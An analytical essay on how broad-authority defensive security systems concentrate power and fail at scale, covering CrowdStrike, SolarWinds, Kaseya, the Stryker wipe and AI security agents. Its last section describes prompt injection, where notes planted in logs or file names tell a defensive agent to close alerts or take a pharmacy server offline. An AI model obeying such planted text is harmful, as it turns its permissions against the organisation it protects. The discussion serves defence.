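# Defensive AI with broad authority as a source of power concentration and single-point failure

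## What is defensive AI with broad authority, and why build it?

Defensive AI is software that uses machine learning to find and stop attacks. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, describes models that learn what normal activity looks like in places such as a power grid or a laboratory that makes DNA to order, then flag departures from it and act to contain the threat. Banks already routinely use simple versions to catch fraudulent payments within milliseconds, and email providers use them to catch phishing messages, which trick people into giving away their passwords. Newer versions use agentic AI. The Australian government's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) applies that term to systems that can plan, decide and act towards a goal on their own, with access to tools and data, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers prompts.

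*Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes three jobs that AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) see for advanced AI: hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. These jobs require very different amounts of authority. A model that finds a bug can just send the fix to the program's owner, but automating the response requires someone to authorize the software to lock accounts and disconnect machines.

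A broad-authority defensive system has wide access to data and the power to act on many systems, all under one controller. The controller is whoever decides what the system does, usually a company or a government agency. A bounded service, by contrast, is a component with a fixed task, limited data, limited permitted actions and its own controller. An example is a junk-mail filter that can only move messages between folders and answers to the firm whose mail it sorts. A national system that reads traffic from thousands of organisations and can cut off a machine in any of them has broad authority. Most real products fall between these two extremes.

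### Five powers

A defence can be broken down into five powers: to observe, judge, act, update and audit. Suppose a hospital installs an endpoint agent, which is security software that runs on each device with high privileges and follows commands from a central console. The agent observes by recording which programs run on a nurse's laptop, which files they open and which addresses they contact. A model in the vendor's cloud judges this record by comparing it with traces of past attacks, and classifies the laptop as infected. The console then acts by ordering the agent to kill the program, lock the nurse's account or take the laptop off the network. The next morning, the vendor updates the defence by sending all its customers a new detection rule, model or version of the agent. Whoever keeps the log of what the agent recorded and did, and decides who may read it, has the power to audit.

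Each of these powers is modest on its own. Someone who can only observe may leak the nurse's browsing history but cannot shut down the ward. Someone who can act, but only on another party's verdict, has no reason of their own to use that power.

The power to update can create the other powers. If the hospital installs new versions automatically, an agent that could only observe on Monday may be able to delete files on Tuesday. A list of what a component may do today is therefore a poor guide to its controller's authority, unless someone else has to approve the updates. Outsiders use auditing to find out how a controller has used its other powers. A controller with all five powers can look into a machine, declare it hostile, disable it, rewrite the rule that would have cleared it, and then edit the log.

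There are still decent reasons to combine these powers. Every hand-off between organisations takes time, and context gets lost. A model that draws on data from ten thousand networks may recognise an attack that looks like noise in any single one. A vendor that has worked out a fix can protect every customer at once. An organisation can therefore end up with a good deal of power over hospitals without seeking it.

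### Misuse, capture and fault

Such a system can do harm in several ways, which call for different remedies. The examples below are invented unless they name a real event.

Misuse is harm done by the people who legitimately control the system. Suppose an interior ministry lawfully runs a national defence system that scans officials' email for malicious attachments, and the minister's staff search the same emails to find out who has been talking to a journalist. This involves no break-in or malfunction, and stronger passwords would not prevent it because the staff already have access.

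Capture happens when an outsider or an internal faction gains control of the system. An attacker might steal the cryptographic key a vendor uses to sign its updates, then send malicious code to every hospital on the customer list. A handful of administrators might lock out their colleagues during a constitutional crisis. Nouri, who wants the United States to build defensive AI on a large scale, argues that builders must harden these models against tampering and examine their supply chains as they would for any national-security asset, because the models will take in sensitive data and sit deep inside critical infrastructure. These are sensible defenses against capture by outsiders, but they don't prevent misuse by the rightful owner, because a well-hardened system carries out its owner's orders more reliably than a poorly secured one.

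A fault is an error that nobody intended. A new detection rule might mistake the software in a drug pump for malware and quarantine it in every hospital within the hour. In July 2024, a defective update from the security vendor CrowdStrike crashed Windows machines around the world. A fault might also go unnoticed, such as a rule that misses one kind of attack on every customer. In either case the defence is a single point of failure, a component whose fault or compromise brings down everything that depends on it.

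Measures that reduce one of these dangers can increase another. Keeping the detection rules secret makes the system harder for outsiders to evade or take over, but it also hides misuse from the public. Rapid updates fix vulnerabilities before attackers find them, though a mistake in an update also spreads before anyone notices. Officials can use an emergency override to halt a system that has gone wrong, so an intruder has a reason to steal access to it.

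### Drexler's case for security services

The most ambitious argument for strong AI defences comes from Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which predates the current products by several years. It responds to a scenario that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2014, in which a single superintelligent agent outgrows everyone else and takes control of the world. Drexler thought this scenario misdescribed how AI develops. Researchers build systems that perform tasks, such as translation or engineering design, and they increasingly automate the work of building more of them. Carried far enough, that process yields what he calls comprehensive AI services, which can perform more or less any task at a superintelligent level, including developing new services, without any single agent that has its own goals in the world.

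His argument about security starts with the claim that if services come first, people will have superintelligent-level tools before anyone builds a superintelligent agent, and they can use those tools to prepare.

Superintelligence brings supercapabilities, which are abilities that are enormous by present standards. It brings superpowers only if one agent is far ahead of everyone else, which people may be able to prevent by preparing. In Bostrom's sense, an agent has a superpower only if its ability in some strategic field, such as hacking or economic production, substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time. An AI that finds software flaws a thousand times faster than any human team would have a supercapability. But if every software maker had already run an equally good system over its own code and fixed the flaws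 it found, the AI would have no superpower, because there would be little left for it to find.

Drexler then asks what a prepared world would look like. Order today already rests on defensive services, from neighbourhood policing to arms control, and a leading difficulty is that nominally defensive systems can also attack. One country's shield alarms its neighbours, who arm in response. He envisages AI applied to what he calls "impartial, genuinely defensive security services", and sketches how people might get them:

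1. Before deployment, teams of AI systems compete, with red teams devising attacks and blue teams devising defences. The simulations favour the attackers in the kinds of thing they can do, and give the defence far greater quantities of resources.
2. Security services that reflect the results go into operation early, with more equipment and computing power than they should need.
3. Continuing surveillance collects enough information to put a reliable upper limit on the physical capabilities of actors who may be untrustworthy.
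4. Continuing physical security measures forestall the threats that remain. Crude measures might need harsh intervention or tight limits on what people may own, and Drexler expects good design to allow milder ones.

Drexler also argues that a whole civilisation, preparing without opposition, could muster far more resources than a lone newcomer, and that people can keep making the important decisions even when events move fast. AI may have to handle tactical moments, while people choose among strategic options at their own pace. Drexler prefers this approach to handing the world to one benevolent superintelligent agent. He doubts that anyone could define human values in a generally acceptable way or build an agent that people would trust with the task, and he expects powerful actors to try to stop any such takeover in advance.

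The claim that services come before agents looks weaker now that attackers and defenders both run agents built on general-purpose language models, although none of these is the world-beating agent he had in mind. He also cites operating systems with mathematically proven security as evidence that hacking need not be a superpower. Such proofs exist, but they cover a small core of code and rely on stated assumptions. Hospitals run a great deal of software outside that core.

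Drexler's own distinction raises a deeper difficulty. He allows the security services arbitrarily large advantages in intelligence collection, planning and the means of physical action. If one controller held all those advantages, that controller may well have a superpower in Bostrom's sense. The rogue agent would be harmless because somebody else had become overwhelmingly strong. The services would have no ambitions of their own, which is some comfort, but an ambitious owner could still misuse them.

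Drexler could reply that he writes of services in the plural, and that they are meant to be impartial. But impartiality depends at least as much on the people who run a service as on its design, and he does not specify in the proposal who would control the services, who could dismiss the controllers, or who would check their work. He acknowledges that the sketch raises more questions than it settles, including questions about enforcement, the entrenchment of constitutional orders, the coexistence of different legal systems, and how the interests of powerful actors could align well enough to bring the arrangement about.

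Drexler comes closest to discussing control when he considers who will do AI research. He writes that fast progress with proprietary tools could concentrate ability in one leading organisation, but that nothing in the technology requires this. The number of organisations, how tightly their tools fit together and how a task breaks into parts are only loosely connected. Policymakers might favour centralisation because it makes central control possible, or they might divide complementary abilities among institutions so that each depends on the others and can see what they are doing. Drexler leaves the choice open. Elsewhere in the report, he argues that designers can keep AI systems from colluding, which would matter a great deal to anyone who chose to divide abilities this way.

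### Why the matter is practical in 2026

Drexler was writing about superintelligence and physical security, but governments and companies now face a narrower version that concerns computer networks. On 27 August 2026 Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies joined OpenAI in signing its open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated within months. The signatories want every organisation to fix its worst weaknesses and build in least privilege, the rule that a person or program holds only the permissions its task needs. They ask security companies to share threat intelligence, governments to coordinate defence and pay for it where budgets are small, and AI developers to give defenders access to models and hands-on help. Some of that was already happening.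 Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, gave selected organisations early use of a model that is very good at finding software flaws.

The letter is a statement of intent. Its signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines, as Sabin (2026) points out in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*. Many of them also sell what they recommend, though that does not make the recommendation wrong. They write that no single company should control the future, but they propose measuring progress by the number of organisations protected, the speed of containment and whether fixes work. A defence could score well on all three while a single firm held all five powers over its customers.

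Three months later, the predicted attacks were happening. On 30 November the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert on agentic offensive frameworks, which are software packages that use language models to automate the stages of a break-in. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. The number of incidents is unclear, and a spokesperson declined to tell Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, how many federal agencies were affected. Britain's NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC adds that the frameworks began as tools for red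 teaming, in which friendly testers attack a system to find its weak points. This is a small example of Drexler's worry about defensive tools that can also attack.

Both agencies stress that the attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses, only faster and in more places. Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, explains why speed alone is enough to cause trouble. An intrusion can now go from first foothold to stolen data in minutes. An alert may arrive in seconds, but, as the security researcher Florian Roth told readers in an essay she cites, the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. The arithmetic is simple. Let *d* be the time a defence needs to detect an attack, *a* the time people need to approve a response, *c* the time to carry it out, and *T* the time the attacker needs. The defence stops the theft only if

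*d* + *a* + *c* < *T*.

If *T* is twenty minutes and *a* is an hour, even perfect detection doesn't help. Defenders have to shorten *a*, lengthen *T*, or limit what the attacker can reach.

CISA recommends some of each. Least privilege and networks divided by internal barriers slow an intruder down and limit the damage. To shorten *a*, the agency tells organisations to name authorised users who can carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) sums this up as advance authorisation, which is fair as long as it is clear that the authorisation goes to designated people inside the organisation under attack, with a short list of rehearsed actions. CISA does not propose letting an AI or an outside agency act at its own discretion. But the inequality creates pressure in that direction. If a person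 with a rehearsed plan takes ten minutes and the attacker takes five, the next step is to let software carry out the containment action, and after that to let it choose the action.

The alert also shows, on a small scale, the tension between dividing a defence and integrating it. CISA wants narrow permissions and segmented networks, but it also wants security logs collected in one central platform, separate from the systems they describe and protected from tampering. The separation helps auditing because an intruder who takes over a server cannot then erase the evidence. But centralising the logs also makes the platform the best place from which to observe everyone.

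Roth draws a different lesson from the speed of attacks. He favours "defensive minimalism", which means reducing what attackers can reach to the smallest set of capabilities people need for their work. This is attractive where it is possible, because it gives nobody new authority over anybody. But it is not enough on its own for a hospital that has to keep old equipment running and patient records online.

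Britain is planning a much larger system, the NCSC's Cyber Shield, which was set out in July 2026. It would use red agents to look for weaknesses and blue agents to defend against attacks in real time, and Computer Weekly reports that they might not need human intervention. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, the plan includes nationwide scanning for exposed flaws, nationwide automated blocking of malicious domains, and agents that work on national operations while individual organisations keep control of them. The last element is an attempt to integrate the country's defences while keeping control divided. Whether it succeeds will depend on details such as who can update the agents, since a hospital has little control over an agent if somebody else can replace its code.

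Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, opens the agency's *One does not simply defend agentically* with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker with a working exploit doesn't need anyone's consent, but a defender who wants to switch off the payroll server has to persuade the people whose pay depends on it.

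The question is which benefits of broad authority would be lost if that authority were divided. Dividing it may sacrifice little speed, since a hospital's own software, acting on the hospital's standing orders, can isolate a laptop as fast as a ministry could. Cheap protection for small organisations seems to need a large supplier, though perhaps not one that also keeps the only log. Detection is harder to divide. If an attacker makes one failed login at each of a thousand companies, no company has reason to worry, and only someone who can combine evidence from all of them can see the pattern.

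## How does privileged security software fail everywhere at once?

An endpoint agent can stop any program on a nurse's laptop because it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices for everything else. Windows and other operating systems run ordinary programs, such as browsers, in user mode, where each program has its own memory and can reach the rest of the machine only through the operating system. The nurse can reopen a browser that crashes, but a crash in kernel code stops the whole laptop.

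CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why vendors accept this risk. CrowdStrike installs a driver, code that runs inside the kernel, on each customer's Windows machines. From there the agent can observe every program that starts and every file that a program writes, changes or deletes, and it can block a malicious program before it does damage. The driver also loads early in startup, ahead of malware that tries to launch before ordinary programs. An agent in user mode would start later, and an intruder with administrator rights could more easily switch it off.

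Agents accept remote instructions because a hospital with 5,000 laptops cannot send a technician to each one whenever a new attack appears. They apply the vendor's rules and run the console's commands without the user's approval.

The size of a failure is roughly the number of machines a bad instruction reaches before somebody stops it, multiplied by the harm it does to each. If a vendor's updates reach 1,000 machines a minute and its engineers need half an hour to notice and withdraw a bad one, it will damage 30,000 machines. At 100,000 machines a minute, it will damage three million, if the vendor's software runs on that many. The harm to each machine depends on the software's privilege. A faulty rule in a junk-mail filter loses some messages, but one in the kernel can stop the machine from starting. Customers pay for reach, speed and privilege because a slow agent with few rights on a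 few machines, though quite safe, would stop few attacks.

### A fault: CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's agent, Falcon, receives some detection rules with each new version of the software and downloads others between versions as small files from the cloud. In February 2024 the company added a template for rules about named pipes, a Windows mechanism that programs use to exchange data and attackers sometimes abuse. Detection engineers fill in the template's fields to describe a suspicious pattern, and the agent compares the entries with activity on the machine. The template's definition listed 21 fields, but the agent's code supplied only 20 values to compare them with.

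This did no harm for five months. Every rule that used the template had a wildcard, which matches anything, in field 21, the last field, so the agent never had to look up the missing value. The twelve automated test cases that CrowdStrike's engineers had chosen to represent normal use also had wildcards in that field, so they didn't expose the problem. The template also passed a stress test, and the first few rules built on it worked on customers' machines.

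On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which specified a real criterion for field 21. The program that checks rules before release approved it because the program was written to expect 21 values from the agent. The agent supplied only 20, so on each customer's machine it tried to read a twenty-first value from memory beyond the end of the list and crashed. Because this happened in the kernel, Windows crashed too. The crash came the next time Windows reported an event of the relevant kind, which on a working computer happens almost immediately.

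CrowdStrike released the rules update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. It sent the update to everyone at once, without first trying it on a small group. The update crashed 8.5 million PCs, and *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) repeats that figure. This is an average of about 109,000 PCs for each minute the update was available.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that had already downloaded it. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download a correction, so somebody had to start each one in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand, often in person. If the disk was encrypted, that person also needed the recovery key. CrowdStrike reports that about 99% of its Windows agents were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage.

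CrowdStrike is right that the rules behind the failure are configuration data and neither code nor a driver, although Cimpanu describes the cause as a faulty kernel driver update. The distinction isn't reassuring, because Microsoft's certification programme tests each new version of the driver with the rule files that exist on that date. A rule that CrowdStrike writes a month later goes to the certified driver without a new certificate. Anyone who wants to know what a vendor can do to a machine therefore has to examine the data that controls the privileged code as well as the code. CrowdStrike says these rules are separate from the machine-learning models in its agent, so AI played no part in this failure, but any defence whose behaviour depends on files that arrive daily will need the same scrutiny.

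### A compromised supplier: SolarWinds and Kaseya

CrowdStrike's engineers were trying to protect their customers, but an update channel works just as well for attackers who want to spy on customers, as SolarWinds customers discovered in 2020.

SolarWinds sells Orion, a platform that companies and government agencies use to monitor and manage their networks. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reports that intruders had been inside the company's systems for at least nine months by October 2019, when they tested their method. They tampered with the build environment, the automated machinery that turns source code into a product customers can install. A tool that investigators named SUNSPOT inserted a back door, SUNBURST, as Orion was being built. The source code that SolarWinds' programmers wrote was unchanged, so rereading it would not have revealed the back door. Customers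 received it in official updates that SolarWinds released between March and June 2020.

The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack* reports that 18,000 of SolarWinds' 300,000 customers downloaded a tainted version of its software. The company puts the number at up to 18,000 and estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them. HSToday's *Neuberger* reports a slightly higher count from Anne Neuberger, the White House official who led the government's response: nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. On either count, more than 99% of the customers who downloaded the tainted version were not hacked.

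They escaped for different reasons. Some had downloaded the update but never installed it. Others had installed it on a server with no internet access, so the back door could not contact the attackers. But many had installed it on a connected server and did not interest the attackers, who wanted intelligence and had good reason to stay inconspicuous. The number of victims is therefore a poor measure of the danger, because it reflects the choices of one careful group of spies. Attackers with other aims might have tried to compromise a number closer to the 18,000. Neuberger similarly said that the potential access "far exceeded the number of known compromises".

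On 2 July 2021, at the start of a holiday weekend in the United States, criminals used Kaseya's VSA software to deliver ransomware, which keeps a victim's files encrypted until the victim pays. VSA is popular with managed service providers, firms that look after computers for businesses too small to employ their own IT staff. A provider uses it to patch its clients' machines and manage their backups and antivirus software from one place (Security Magazine, *Up to 1500 businesses affected by Kaseya supply chain ransomware attack*, 2021).

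CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack* attributes the break-ins to a vulnerability in the version of VSA that providers run on their own premises. The Kaseya attackers broke into the providers' VSA servers and used them to send commands to the machines they managed, so they did not need to tamper with an official update as the SolarWinds intruders had.

In a statement quoted in Vumetric's *Kaseya* (2021), Kaseya said the criminals had breached only about 50 of its more than 35,000 customers. It soon revised the figure to about 60, or less than 0.2%. But each of those customers was a provider with authority over other people's computers, and through them the attack reached as many as 1,500 businesses, about 25 per provider. The criminals encrypted the files of businesses, such as dental practices, that may never have heard of Kaseya.

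The exposure was far larger. Before the attack, researchers at DIVD, a Dutch volunteer group that looks for vulnerabilities and reports them to software makers, had found several flaws in VSA. Their first internet scan found more than 2,000 managed service providers with VSA portals online, and they thought the potential victims might number in the millions. Kaseya fixed most of the flaws after that scan, so the 2,000 figure overstates how many providers were still open to attack on 2 July.

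Kaseya learned of the attack at about 2 p.m. that day. In its press release, Kaseya (2021) says that it reacted within an hour and saved thousands of businesses from devastation. The company is praising itself, but it did act quickly. It shut down the VSA servers it ran in the cloud and told customers to turn off their own. CISA notes that Kaseya found no sign of a breach among its cloud customers. But shutting down a defensive system in an emergency also removes its protection. Providers lost the tool they used to patch their clients' machines, and Kaseya did not begin restoring service until 11 July.

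### A captured console: Stryker, March 2026

Stryker, which makes surgical tools, implants and hospital beds, managed its employees' devices through Microsoft Intune. Intune lets an administrator erase a laptop or phone remotely, which is a sensible precaution in case one is lost. On 11 March 2026 an intruder used this feature to erase devices across much of the company, without needing a faulty or poisoned update. A letter from the chief executive of Stryker (2026) confirms that the intruder wiped laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers through Intune.

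*Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) relays an account that the news site BleepingComputer obtained from a source familiar with the incident. The attacker took over an administrator's account, used it to create a new account with the highest level of authority, and issued wipe commands between 5 and 8 a.m. UTC, the middle of the night at Stryker's headquarters in Michigan.

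Accounts differ on how many devices the attacker wiped. A group called Handala claimed more than 200,000 servers, phones and other systems. BleepingComputer's source put the number at nearly 80,000 devices. Kevin Lobo, the chief executive, later told investors that the attack had wiped 40,000 laptops, according to MedTech Dive. Lobo's figure fits the source's if phones and servers made up the other half. Handala benefits from seeming frightening, so its figure deserves little weight.

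The US Justice Department says that Iran's intelligence ministry used Handala's website to claim credit for the attack.

Stryker first said that it had found no malware. Its *Customer Updates* (2026) corrected this on 23 March, reporting that the attacker had run commands through a malicious file that hid the activity but could not spread. The wiping was still done through Intune. Security software looks for hostile programs, and the wipe commands were legitimate Intune commands, sent from the real console by an account with the required permissions.

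Ordering, shipping and manufacturing stopped for weeks, and Stryker restored operations only in the first week of April. Hospitals postponed some surgeries because personalised implants arrived late. Quarterly sales grew 2.6%, compared with 10% or more in each quarter of the previous year, though Lobo said the company had not permanently lost any business.

Stryker's medical products kept working. Its communication tools for hospitals ran on Amazon's cloud or the hospitals' own servers, its patient-monitoring platform ran on Google's cloud, and Intune had no authority over any of them. The damage did not extend beyond the systems Intune controlled, which is some evidence for keeping a management console's authority narrow.

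A week later CISA (2026) urged organisations to apply least privilege to administrators, adopt logins that resist phishing, and require a second administrator's approval for drastic actions such as wiping devices. A speed limit would also help, since few companies need to erase 80,000 devices in three hours. If Intune had capped wipes at 100 an hour, the attacker could have erased about 300 devices in that time. But an attacker with the highest level of authority might raise the limit, so someone independent of the console's administrators would have to control it.

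### Staged rollout and customer control

CrowdStrike fixed the bug within weeks. Its build tools now check that the number of fields matches the number of values, and the agent checks the length of a list before reading from it. These repairs prevent a repeat of the same accident, but staged rollout is more useful against accidents with other causes, because nobody has to predict what will go wrong.

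Under the new procedure, CrowdStrike sends a rule first to a small group of test machines, called canaries, and then to successively wider groups, called rings. After each step, engineers check for reports of crashes or a surge of false alarms, and they withdraw the rule if they find either. Had the July file gone first to 1% of the machines it eventually crashed, it would have brought down 85,000 of them, and the other 99% would have kept running.

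Microsoft now requires security vendors in its partner programme to release updates gradually through deployment rings and monitor the results, according to *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025).

CrowdStrike also gives customers more control over where and when they receive the rules. A hospital can try a new rule on its office computers before using it in intensive care. This divides the power to update between the vendor, which writes the rule, and the hospital, which decides when to accept it. The arrangement suits large hospitals better than small clinics, which may have nobody to make the decision. It also relies on some customers accepting a rule before others do. If they all wait a day to see how it affects the others, a faulty rule will still reach them all at once, a day later.

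Neither measure does much against a quiet compromise. The SolarWinds back door did not crash anything, so a canary group would have found nothing wrong with the update. Nobody exposed the back door until December 2020, months after its release. Customers who never installed it were safe, but few organisations could have put off updating for most of a year. In response, SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments with separate credentials and compares the results, so an intruder would have to make the same change in all three.

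### Moving security products out of the kernel

Another approach is to reduce the harm a bad update can do to each machine. Microsoft began work on this in September 2024, two months after the CrowdStrike outage, and consulted the main security vendors on the design. The resulting Windows endpoint security platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026.

Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) describes a design in which Windows itself collects information about files, running programs and system settings, and passes it to the security product, which now runs in user mode. The product decides what to block, and Windows enforces the decision. If the product crashes, Windows should keep running. If one of its rules causes trouble during startup, Windows has recovery mechanisms to restore the machine.

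The move is only beginning. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to release products that use the platform by the end of 2026. Six others, including CrowdStrike and Microsoft's own Defender, are scheduled for the first half of 2027, though Defender's release will be a preview. Cimpanu stresses that the products will only partly make the transition. CrowdStrike says that the platform will "augment" Falcon's kernel-level protection, which suggests that Falcon will keep its kernel driver. In 2024 the company argued that Windows needed significant work before a robust security product could work without a kernel driver.

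Even moving security software entirely into user mode would not change its reach or speed. An agent in user mode that can block programs could still block the software in every customer's drug pumps. The move would not have helped Stryker either, because a wipe command does not depend on a crash. Security vendors would also depend on one component from Microsoft, which competes with them, and this would add to the software monoculture. Cimpanu thinks Microsoft involved the vendors in the design to avoid accusations that it favours Defender.

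For machines that still fail to start, Microsoft has built quick machine recovery, which lets it send a repair over the internet to a computer stuck in recovery mode. In July 2024 this might have saved technicians from having to visit many machines in person. It is on by default in the home edition of Windows 11, while administrators decide whether to use it in the business editions. It also gives a single company another way to change a very large number of machines, so it needs the same protection as the channels whose failures it is meant to repair.

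### What do slower updates cost?

Staged rollout leaves customers in the last ring exposed while they wait. CrowdStrike sends rules between software versions to respond quickly to new attacks, and attackers have become faster. Dan Lohrmann of the IT services company Presidio says in *10 Major Cyberattacks And Data Breaches In 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026) that the time to respond has shrunk from days to seconds. This is one practitioner's impression, not a measurement, but it fits the warnings from CISA and the NCSC.

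The Kaseya attack shows the harm a late fix can do. DIVD had reported the flaws privately, and Kaseya fixed most of them, but one that leaked login credentials took longer. Criminals attacked while Kaseya was still preparing a fix for the flaw they used. The delay came from writing the fix, not from releasing it in stages, so the harm to the 1,500 affected businesses isn't evidence of how much harm a staged release would do.

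A rough calculation shows what one would need to know. Let *p* be the chance that an update is bad enough to crash machines, and *s* the share of machines that staging would spare. Let *w* be the average wait in hours, *q* the share of waiting machines that attackers break into each hour and that the update would have protected, and *k* the number of times worse a break-in is than a crash. Staging is worth it if

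*p* × *s* > *k* × *q* × *w*.

Suppose that one update in 10,000 is disastrous, staging spares 99% of machines, a break-in is ten times as bad as a crash, and the average wait is four hours. Staging is then worthwhile as long as attackers break into fewer than about 2.5 waiting machines per million each hour. With a wait of fifteen minutes, the threshold rises to about 40 per million. These inputs are invented, and the hardest to find is the true value of *q*, the hourly break-in rate. Microsoft's announcement of its staging requirement doesn't include an estimate. The rate must also vary, from nearly zero for a rule about an obscure espionage tool to very high when a worm is spreading.

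The formula probably understates the case for staging, because it counts a million simultaneous crashes the same as a million separate ones. When one hospital's computers fail, ambulances can go to another hospital, but not if the same update has disabled both. A worm can also cause simultaneous failures, so the risk of them is not always a reason to wait.

How long a vendor delays the full release of an update matters more than whether it delays at all. The CrowdStrike fault showed itself almost immediately, so releasing the update to a first group of machines for a few minutes would probably have caught it. A flaw that only gives attackers a way in may take months to find. In November 2026, for instance, Microsoft told customers that an attacker had exploited a bug that a July update had introduced in one of its identity-monitoring services. No tolerable delay would catch many flaws of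 that kind, and a vendor that waited months would leave its customers exposed to other threats in the meantime.

Vendors could therefore keep the first ring short and move urgent updates through the later rings faster. They should be reluctant to let any update skip the first ring, however urgent it seems. CrowdStrike's 19 July file was a response to new attack techniques, and an intruder who controlled a vendor's release system would mark a malicious update as urgent.

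## What changes when the privileged defender is an AI agent?

CrowdStrike's driver crashed because it followed a bad rule exactly. An AI agent works from a goal its owner gives it, such as finding out whether a laptop is infected, rather than from exact rules. A language model chooses a step, carries it out with a tool, and uses the result to choose the next one. The agent can therefore deal with an attack that no rule describes, but its owner cannot list in advance everything it might do with its permissions.

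### What agents do, and what they have permission to do

On 20 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, released *AI and Cybersecurity*, a technology assessment based on published research, interviews and a multi-day expert meeting. It describes defenders using generative AI to find vulnerabilities in source code, analyse network traffic and sift large amounts of network data quickly. Of the five powers, these uses mostly involve observing and judging.

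*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI agents with older monitoring tools, which compare a stream of data with fixed thresholds. An agent that detects an odd login can check the same user's other machines, fetch more logs and, in some designs, start containing the intruder within moments. The survey ranks AI systems on five levels of autonomy. Level 0 systems give fixed answers, level 2 systems use tools according to preset logic, and level 4 systems plan, act and learn continuously. The survey rates the risk at level 4 as very high, partly because such systems are hard to audit.

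NATO's work is mostly at the cautious end. Zorz (2026), in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, reports that the alliance's core institutions have used up to 300 billion tokens in a month. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so someone reading 250 words a minute would need 15 million hours to read that much, which is a month's full-time work for more than 90,000 people. The count includes the models' output and probably a lot of text they processed more than once, but NATO's staff could still check only a tiny part of it.

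OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists the kinds of authorised work supported by Daybreak, its programme for vetted defenders: reviewing software, investigating suspicious activity, confirming vulnerabilities, and developing and testing fixes. A model can review software with only a copy of the code. Investigating suspicious activity means reading logs, which may show who has been talking to whom, and testing a fix takes a spare machine. None of these jobs requires the power to disconnect a live server.

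People also check the results. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, used several frontier models to look for flaws in 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 of the potential flaws and confirmed 95% of those. Poland's national response team used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the operating system of one brand of network equipment, but its researchers directed the search and checked the findings on real devices.

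Participants in NATO's 2026 Crossed Swords exercise built AI agents for cyber operations, with an emphasis on keeping humans in charge. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the exercise as training in offensive operations, so it is weak evidence about how an agent would behave when defending a hospital's network.

Hospitals are more likely to get an agent from a supplier than to build one. OpenAI has announced more than 35 partner products and services that use its models, and a pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares threat intelligence with thousands of American public bodies, including hospitals and schools. If a security vendor adds an agent to software that already runs with high privileges, the agent may inherit those privileges and reach the hospital in a routine update. One model's errors could also appear in many products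 at once.

### Instructions hidden in the evidence

Unlike a conventional security program, a language model might follow an instruction it finds in a log file, because it receives its owner's instructions and the material it is examining as a single run of text, and only its training helps it tell them apart. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting attack, indirect prompt injection. Even without an account on the agent's system, an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or document, and an agent that retrieves it may carry them out.

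An intruder in a hospital's network can put a note in a file name, an email or a code comment claiming that the activity is an approved test and that the alert should be closed. If the agent accepts the note, the result is a missed action. Other text might convince the agent that the pharmacy's server is the source of the attack and lead it to take the pharmacy offline, which is a false action. Both cases are a form of capture. Stryker's attacker had to take over an administrator's account, whereas a successful injection uses the agent's own permissions.

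Kim and colleagues identify seven ways in which an agent's design affects its security. The three that matter most here are how much it relies on outside data, how sensitive the data it can reach is, and what actions it can take. More freedom in any of these makes the agent more useful but also increases the risk. A designer can restrict a scheduling assistant to trusted documents, but a defensive agent has to read what attackers write, so its designer has to limit the sensitive data it can reach and the actions it can take.

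Older security software reads hostile files too, and attackers can exploit bugs in the code that opens them. But once the vendor has fixed such a bug, that attack no longer works. Training a model to ignore planted instructions makes injection succeed less often without ruling it out, so the success rate matters, and so does the number of attempts. Let *p* be the chance that one planted instruction works and *n* the number of attempts. The chance that at least one works is

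1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each planted instruction has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who plants 300 has a 95% chance that at least one works. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody reacts to the failures, which is probably too pessimistic. Logs rarely contain sentences addressed to an AI, so a failed injection is good evidence of an attack, and an alert defender would respond well before the 300th.

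Attackers can practise in private. GAO describes a case from June 2026 in which an attacker had several AI agents test malicious code against different security products in a laboratory to learn how to evade them. An attacker could use the same laboratory to test hidden instructions against a commercial security agent, and might already know that the first instructions sent to victims would work.

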